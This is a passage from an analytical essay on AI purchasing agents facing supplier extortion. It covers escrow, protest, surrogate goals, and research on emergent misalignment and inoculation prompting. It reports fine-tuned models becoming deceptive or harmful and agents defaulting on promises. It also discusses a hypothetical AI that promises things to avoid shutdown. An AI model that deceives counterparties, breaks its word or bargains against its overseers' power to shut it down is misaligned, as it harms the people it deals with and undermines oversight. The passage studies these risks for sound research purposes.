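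The agent can also say that it lacks authority to change the price, if that is true. The retailer can make it true by reserving price changes for a manager. Schelling noted that a negotiator with rigid instructions can hold out more convincingly than one who is free to concede. The tactic works less well if the supplier can phone the manager. If the agent does have the authority, this claim is another lie, and the supplier may remember that the agent approved a price change last month.

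A third way is to agree under open protest. The agent might write that it accepts the $10,000 charge because it has no time to buy elsewhere, that it doesn't think the supplier is entitled to the money, and that the retailer may dispute the charge after delivery. The supplier then knows what to expect, and the message helps the retailer prove duress later.

The agent could offer to place the $10,000 in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it until an arbiter decides who should get it. This would reduce the risk that the supplier reads the protest and keeps the goods. A supplier with a genuine freight bill has good reason to accept, because the money is set aside and its receipts support its claim. A bluffing supplier expects the arbiter to rule against it, so escrow gives it little reason to deliver. If it would still rather deliver than default, the retailer gets its goods at the old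 price.

Publishing the rule in advance has a similar effect to protesting, but only if the supplier has seen it. A retailer that puts the rule on page 40 of its standard terms can't assume that a small supplier's agent has read it. The retailer's agent should therefore mention the rule when it receives a threat.

### Deals that the retailer regrets

An agent that is allowed to break coerced promises has a reason to conclude that a promise was coerced. Suppose a retailer's agent agrees to an honest supplier's $10,000 freight charge, the sale then goes badly, and the retailer wants its money back. The supplier had said that the goods would not arrive in time without the payment. An agent tasked with saving the retailer money could easily decide that this was a threat.

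Even a fairly accurate agent would wrong many honest suppliers. Suppose suppliers make 100 late requests for price increases, and 10 of them are extortion. If the agent recognises nine of the ten but mistakes one in ten honest requests for threats, it will disown 18 promises, half of them to honest suppliers. If wishful reasoning raises its error rate on honest requests to 20%, it will disown 27 promises, two-thirds of them to honest suppliers.

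To limit this sort of hindsight, the agent should record at the time, before anyone knows how the sale went, that it regards the message as a threat and why. If it recorded an ordinary price change on Tuesday, the retailer should need new evidence to claim in March that the deal was coerced. The record isn't enough by itself, because an agent could protect its principal by labeling every deal as coerced. Telling the supplier promptly after delivery discourages this, since suppliers will soon stop dealing with a retailer that sends such notices after every purchase.

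The retailer could also have a second model read the messages without telling it how the deal turned out or which side it is working for. Withholding this information should make the model less likely to favor the retailer. It may still make the same mistakes as the first agent, especially if both run on the same underlying model.

Another useful condition is that the retailer return any benefit it received. In the original case it has nothing to return, because it had already bought the goods. If a threat led it to order additional goods, it should send them back or pay what they are worth. This condition would also discourage a false claim against the supplier that replaced the flooded stock. The retailer has sold those goods, so it would have to pay their fair value and could save at most the unfair part of the premium.

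When they sign their contract, the retailer and supplier could also agree to have an outside arbiter settle such disputes quickly. British law already does something like this for construction, where either side can have an adjudicator decide a dispute, normally within 28 days. The losing side has to comply but can still go to court later.

An arbiter discourages false claims better if losing is expensive. Suppose the retailer must pay the promised sum D plus a fixed contribution X to the supplier's costs if it loses, and nothing if it wins. If its chance of winning is p, and we ignore the arbiter's fee, disputing the promise is cheaper than paying when

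(1 − p)(D + X) < D, or p > X / (D + X).

If X is zero, the retailer should dispute every promise it has any chance of escaping. If D and X are both $10,000, it should dispute a promise only when it expects to win more than half the time. An X that high would also discourage some real victims with weak evidence. If a losing supplier also has to pay the retailer $10,000, the retailer needs only a better than one in three chance of winning to justify a dispute, and extortion becomes less attractive. The parties would need to keep X close to their likely costs, since courts may not enforce a clause that simply punishes the loser.

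### Who should decide?

The retailer should decide whether to honor the commitment. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Model Spec, OpenAI's models should not treat a prediction of a user's decision as a decision the user has already made. An agent that is sure its retailer would refuse to pay should therefore still ask. Ideally, someone other than the buyer whose budget would cover the $10,000 should answer. If the supplier objects, the arbiter should make the final decision, because the retailer is no more impartial than its agent.

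The agent should not have to support a decision with false statements. If a manager wants to avoid a genuine freight charge by calling it extortion, the agent can tell the supplier that the retailer disputes the charge, but it should not claim that it felt threatened when its own record shows otherwise. Askell and Carlsmith would have Claude openly decline that part of the task.

A supplier may make its demand at night or on a holiday so that no manager can answer. The retailer should prepare by naming deputies, keeping someone on call in the days before a sale, and telling the agent how much it may spend in an emergency. If nobody answers, the agent should ask for time, look for other sellers, and then offer escrow or agreement under protest.

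If the supplier rejects all of these and wants cash within the hour, the agent has to choose between losing $10,000 and possibly losing $100,000. A payment under protest is easier to reverse than a missed sale, so an agent that has authority to pay and no contrary instructions should probably do so if it thinks the threat is real. But suppliers that learn of this default will send more demands on holidays. A retailer that would rather accept an occasional missed sale needs to tell its agent so beforehand. An agent should never pay the hacker on its own initiative, because the payment doesn't secure the data and may be illegal.

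The agent is under much less time pressure once the goods have arrived. If the manager is still away when the invoice falls due, the agent should pay the original price, hold back the $10,000, and tell the supplier that the retailer is reviewing the charge. That way the retailer does not confirm the agreement by accident. At 8% annual interest, paying the $10,000 a week late would cost the retailer about $15.

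## Does training an agent to resist extortion make it less reliable?

A retailer can put its rule on coerced promises in its agent's instructions, but a developer might prefer to train the agent to follow the rule even when those instructions don't mention threats. The aim would be extortion-resistance, a disposition that makes threatening the agent unprofitable. The effect on how reliably the agent keeps ordinary promises probably depends on which response the training teaches. An agent trained to refuse threats at the outset makes no promise to break, whereas one trained to agree and later withhold the money practises breaking its word. Experiments with other bad habits suggest that this one could spread to ordinary promises, though nobody appears to have tested it.

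### Refusing, defaulting and protesting

Suppose a developer collects several thousand conversations in which a supplier demands $10,000 to release goods it has already sold, and trains a retailer's buying agent to imitate the responses. If the agent in the examples refuses while the supplier still has the goods, it can do so without lying, and no invoice follows. If it writes "agreed", takes the goods and ignores the invoice, the developer is training the buying agent to make false promises. The developer could also have the agent accept under open protest and dispute the charge after delivery. The retailer would still withhold the $10,000, but the supplier would have been warned.

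Even training on honest refusals could do harm if the agent learns to see threats where there are none. A supplier that wants $10,000 more for next year's contract states a demand, a deadline and a consequence, just as an extortionist does. An agent that mistakes this for extortion may walk away from a supplier the retailer needs, or accept the price and later go back on the agreement.

Training data could teach an agent to mistake lawful bargaining for extortion. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a prompt listing "effective threats" that a model should give in to. They include threats from a kidnapper, a competitor who will open a store nearby unless he gets a 15% discount, and an employee who will join a rival, with her inside knowledge, unless she gets a reasonable raise. The list did no harm in that study,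 where the goal was for models to give in to such demands. But a developer who reused it to teach refusal would train the agent to treat much lawful bargaining as extortion.

An agent trained to break coerced promises might also start to break ordinary ones. For example, after learning to ignore invoices from extortionists, it might ignore legitimate invoices that are inconvenient to pay.

Finally, suppliers may come to doubt the agent's word even if it treats them exactly as before. Suppose an honest supplier can get around a dock strike by paying $10,000 for air freight, which it will bill to the retailer at $10,500. If it gains nothing else by delivering on time, it needs to be about 95% sure of payment. If reading that the agent "resists extortion" lowers its confidence from 99% to 90%, it will leave the goods at the port. The retailer then loses its $100,000 sale, even though its agent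 would have paid.

### Surrogate goals

A developer can protect a principal by giving the agent a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats toward something whose loss does not hurt the principal. This does not require teaching the agent to break promises or refuse more often. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, so Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely as before to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

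Defaulting would leave the bluffing supplier described earlier $16,000 worse off than delivering at the old price. If the retailer's agent had a surrogate goal, the supplier could instead threaten to deliver the goods and burn $16,000. When the agent refused, the retailer would still have its sale.

This works only if the supplier believes the agent treats the two threats alike. If the agent refuses the harmless threat more readily, the supplier does better by threatening to withhold the goods. If the agent treats them exactly alike, the supplier has no reason to prefer either and may still choose the harmful one. The developer could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, but then a supplier that had never heard of surrogate goals would meet more refusals and might carry out more of its threats.

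The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, treats surrogate goals as a kind of safe Pareto improvement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, and spares at least one side some harm. The sides don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be, and neither has to demand more or less than before.

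In a different safe Pareto improvement, both agents bargain as usual but commit to a less destructive fallback if they deadlock and have both proposed the same one. In the dispute over "exceptional" freight costs, for example, the supplier might ship the goods while the retailer puts $10,000 in escrow.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several unsolved problems with these schemes. The two sides may prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. Making conflict less damaging could also encourage both to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless, and a side that expects this may refuse to take part. Finally, a surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments.

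Training an agent to have a surrogate goal teaches it to respond to one kind of threat as it already responds to another. This is attractive for reliability because the training teaches it nothing about breaking promises. But the retailer still loses as much money to extortion as before, and a surrogate goal doesn't determine whether the agent should pay an invoice once the goods have arrived.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

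Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal without changing in other ways. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected most of them by hand. Each scenario came with three versions of a threat. In one, a dishonest company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Depending on the version, it threatens to spread damaging rumors about him, to burn the same amount of its own money, or to spend the money on something neither side cares about. The researchers put each threat to a model 20 times and recorded how often the model gave in.

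In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. That would have made the experiment trivial, because a model that refuses everything already treats all threats alike. Other models gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to severe, credible threats and ignore pointless ones, so the experiment does not show how readily these models would have given in on their own.

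They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a small set of examples. They trained GPT-3.5 to respond to a threat to burn money the same way that it, or in some versions GPT-4, had responded to the matching real threat.

The third method left the model unchanged and split the work into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If the message did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat of the same cost, and a fresh copy of the model answered the rewritten message. That copy never saw the original, so it could not refuse because burning money would do no harm. Messages without such a threat went straight to the last step. The fourth method was the same, except that a version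 of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task did the rewriting.

The researchers scored each method by squaring the difference between the original model's chance of giving in to the real threat and the modified system's chance of giving in to the threat to burn money. A squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. With only 20 tries per threat, luck alone produces a large apparent error. A model that gives in to each threat exactly half the time will typically show a gap of about 16 percentage points between its two observed rates. The researchers subtracted the expected effect of this noise, so some of their estimated errors came out slightly below zero.

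They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money without threatening anyone, for example in an art installation. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. An agent with a well-made surrogate goal should act in these cases as it did before it had the goal.

| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Change in behavior when nobody made a threat |
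|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Just over 5% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method both left responses to real threats almost unchanged, and neither noticeably lowered models' scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on those tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4. It also lowered a few models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

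The 9% change after fine-tuning is the most relevant figure for a developer who wants to train extortion-resistance. The training worked as intended when there was a threat, but it also changed the model's behaviour when there was none. The three-step method largely avoided this because it passed ordinary messages to the unmodified model. A developer could handle coerced promises in the same way, using one model to detect threats and an unmodified model for everything else. Detection would be harder, though, since a threat to burn banknotes is much easier to recognise than a bad-faith reading of a freight clause.

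These results have limits. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and it is now several generations old. With the three-step method, that model produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a buying agent can also stall, call another seller or protest. Most importantly, no model promised to pay later, so the results can't show whether any of the methods would make an agent less likely to keep its word.

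### How one bad habit spreads

Training a model to do something wrong on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In the best-known experiment on this, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also became more willing to deceive and gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with none before. The newer GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

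Deception seems especially likely to spread. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior outside the subject of the training. Deception was the behavior that changed most in nine of the 13 datasets. They report each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

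A model whose rate of deceptive answers rose from 60% to 76% would score 0.4. The models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of test cases, so a large score can reflect a fairly small rise.

Average susceptibility across all eight behaviors ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's score may be near zero only because the training method reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception. A developer that checked only its agent's overall behavior could therefore miss a rise in deception, the change that matters most to suppliers.

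A financial example is closer to the retailer's business. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. MASK tests whether models will state what they believe when under pressure to lie.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the more similar a test question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. They measured similarity using the original model's internal activity, and the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73 on average. If the same holds for promises, an agent that has learned to default on coerced surcharges would be most likely to default on honest late charges, such as the air freight bill, because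 they resemble the training examples.

Some researchers think the effect is more fragile than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, and at first found that a handful of good examples removed it. The quick recovery depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behavior. Accidental features of a dataset can therefore make a habit look easier or harder to remove than it is.

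Stopping the training early is unlikely to help. Betley and colleagues ruled it out as a solution because, although models started learning to write insecure code before the broader misbehavior could be detected, they were still getting better at it after the misbehavior appeared. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less spread to other behavior.

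### Telling the model why

Withholding money from an extortionist is easier to defend than slipping security flaws into a customer's program, and the reason for an action seems to affect what a model learns from it. Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code, but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Those models did not show similar misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model generalizes from the bad intent apparent in its training examples.

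Other researchers have turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that calls for the unwanted behavior, then remove it when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found in four settings that models learned less of an unwanted behavior when the training prompts asked for it.

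Tan and colleagues also found that models trained this way on insecure code kept writing insecure code after the instruction was removed, but were much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. A developer would similarly want an agent that still withholds coerced surcharges but is honest in its other dealings. The developer might add to each training example a statement that the supplier threatened to withhold goods it owed, and that the retailer does not consider itself bound by promises made under such threats.

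The separation can be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the models trained on insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 looked normal on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o barely changed. In another test, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip, but never when asked about boredom on a road trip.

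Mixing helpful conversations into the training data hid the misalignment without removing it. Models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of ordinary questions. When asked to format their answers like code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 43% of the time. Training GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41% in the code format.

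An instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought the behavior back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found this too when researchers tried to confine risky advice to prompts containing a special marker. The model often still gave bad advice when the prompt said the marker did not apply, although this varied widely between training runs.

For a buying agent, the cues might be words like "surcharge", "urgent" or "unless", which honest suppliers use too. The agent could pay every ordinary invoice in the developer's tests, then default on a real one because the supplier wrote "we can't ship unless you cover the freight". Even a note from the retailer saying that the supplier made no threat might cause the agent to default, because the note mentions threats.

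A developer can reduce this risk by training a model on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues found less leakage when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers than when it learned from another model's. When the prompt included the exact training instruction, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. When the instruction was only similar, the problem disappeared in the version trained on its own answers. Training on written reasoning also helped.

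An explanation alone may not be enough. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that training on documents about how a model should behave can improve its behavior in new situations, but that it works less well when neither the documents nor the later training includes examples of the behavior. A developer that trains its model on essays about duress should therefore also include many cases in which the agent pays an honest supplier when the payment comes at a bad time for the retailer.

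None of these experiments taught a model a principled exception to promise-keeping. Most taught it to harm or mislead the person it was helping, which is a poor comparison for openly refusing to pay an extortionist. But a well-meant exception could still affect other behavior, because Tan and colleagues found some spread even after training a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music, which is harmless. The comparison with insecure code is closest when the agent writes "agreed" without meaning it, because those examples reward concealment from the other party, whatever the agent's reason. A developer can instead train the agent to respond honestly, by refusing or by protesting openly.

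### Would trained promise-keeping last?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent's habit of keeping promises would not survive in a far more capable system, even if training it to resist extortion did no damage. The essay considers an AI that people could still shut down, and that promises them a share of the future if they let it become superintelligent.

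The essay argues that people keep promises that no longer benefit them because evolution had difficulty producing creatures that keep their word only when their reputation is at stake, so it gave people a general distaste for cheating. AI training works differently and is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Even if developers trained a system on examples of kept deals, and some preference for keeping them lasted into superintelligence, the essay predicts that this preference would become something strange, much as an appetite that once helped people survive now draws them to ice cream. The system would also have no practical reason to keep its side of a deal, since nobody could punish it.

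The AI in the essay makes its promise to avoid being shut down, so the promise may itself be coerced, although the essay does not discuss this. Whether the prospect of shutdown counts as a threat depends on whether people are entitled to shut the AI down, as they presumably are if it is dangerous. A system that had learned that coerced promises aren't binding could easily argue that it was threatened and need not keep its promise. This is a reason to teach agents a narrow exception, which applies only when the other side has no right to do what it threatens, instead of teaching them that any pressure cancels a promise.

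The essay's argument is less worrying when applied to a buying agent. The essay accepts that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people and that training still largely governs what they do. A court can also still hold the retailer liable, whatever its agent does. The retailer already faces a small version of the essay's problem, in which a promise passes to a different mind, because it may replace its model between the agreement in November and the invoice in January, but the company remains liable after the change.

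The essay also accepts that a promise can bind when the other side can tell who will keep their word. It argues that people probably never could with a superintelligence, because they would have to predict how a mind they can't read will reason once it is more capable than they are. A supplier owed $10,000 has a much easier task. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could make commitments credible by handing them to subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. A retailer could use a simple program to pay every freight charge backed by a carrier's receipt, and let suppliers inspect its rules. The supplier would then need to trust only that the program will run as written and that its account holds enough money.

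### An experiment that would test the conflict

To find out whether extortion-resistance damages reliability, researchers would need to train otherwise identical agents in different ways and compare how they treat honest suppliers. Domingues and colleagues offer a useful model. For nearly every harmful dataset, they trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers, so that any difference had to come from the answers. Here, every version would see the same supplier messages:

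| Version | What the agent does in the training examples |
|---|---|
| Control | Agrees to the coerced surcharge and pays it |
| Refuser | Refuses while the supplier still has the goods |
| Defaulter | Agrees, receives the goods and ignores the invoice |
| Defaulter with reasons | Does the same, but the prompt explains why the retailer is not bound |
| Protester | Agrees under open protest and disputes the charge after delivery |

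The researchers should also test an untrained agent with a separate threat detector, modelled on the three-step method. Each version needs several training runs, because results can vary widely between runs by chance. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, some runs of the same training never produced the unwanted behavior, while others produced it 90% of the time.

The researchers would then run each version through the experiment proposed earlier, which compares coerced surcharges with honest bills. None of the suppliers would have appeared in training, and some would bargain hard over a new contract. The main measure would be how often each version pays the honest suppliers, compared with the control. If the control pays 95% of these bills, the researchers would need roughly 435 separate cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%. Repeating a few cases many times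 would not be a substitute, since the results would depend on the details of those cases.

They should also record how often each version refuses or walks away from a hard bargainer, to detect whether it mistakes pressure for extortion. They could have the agent write down privately what it intends to do before it replies to the supplier, as Shi and colleagues did in their repeated games. These notes would help show whether an agent that defaults had planned all along not to pay, which would mean it has learned to deceive, or changed its mind when the invoice arrived, which is a different fault.

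Two other causes of broken promises could confuse the results. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their software does not allow them to do, so the researchers should confirm that every agent has a working way to pay and knows about it. An agent may also drop a promise because someone told it to. In the simulated workplace in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, even though only the person owed the promise should be able to release the agent from it. Some test cases should therefore include a colleague who tells the agent to forget the invoice.

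To look for hidden effects, the researchers would reword the honest invoices to resemble the training examples, adding deadlines, the word "unless", or a note that nobody has made a threat. A version that pays 95% of plainly worded bills but only 70% of the reworded ones would pass a normal test and still leave some honest suppliers unpaid.

The last part would measure trust by having other agents or people play suppliers who decide whether to pay for air freight before the retailer reimburses them. Some would know only that the buying agent was trained to resist extortion, and others would also see its payment record. If the agent pays honest bills as reliably as the control, but suppliers who know only about its training demand payment in advance, the developer needs to publish the payment record rather than change the training.
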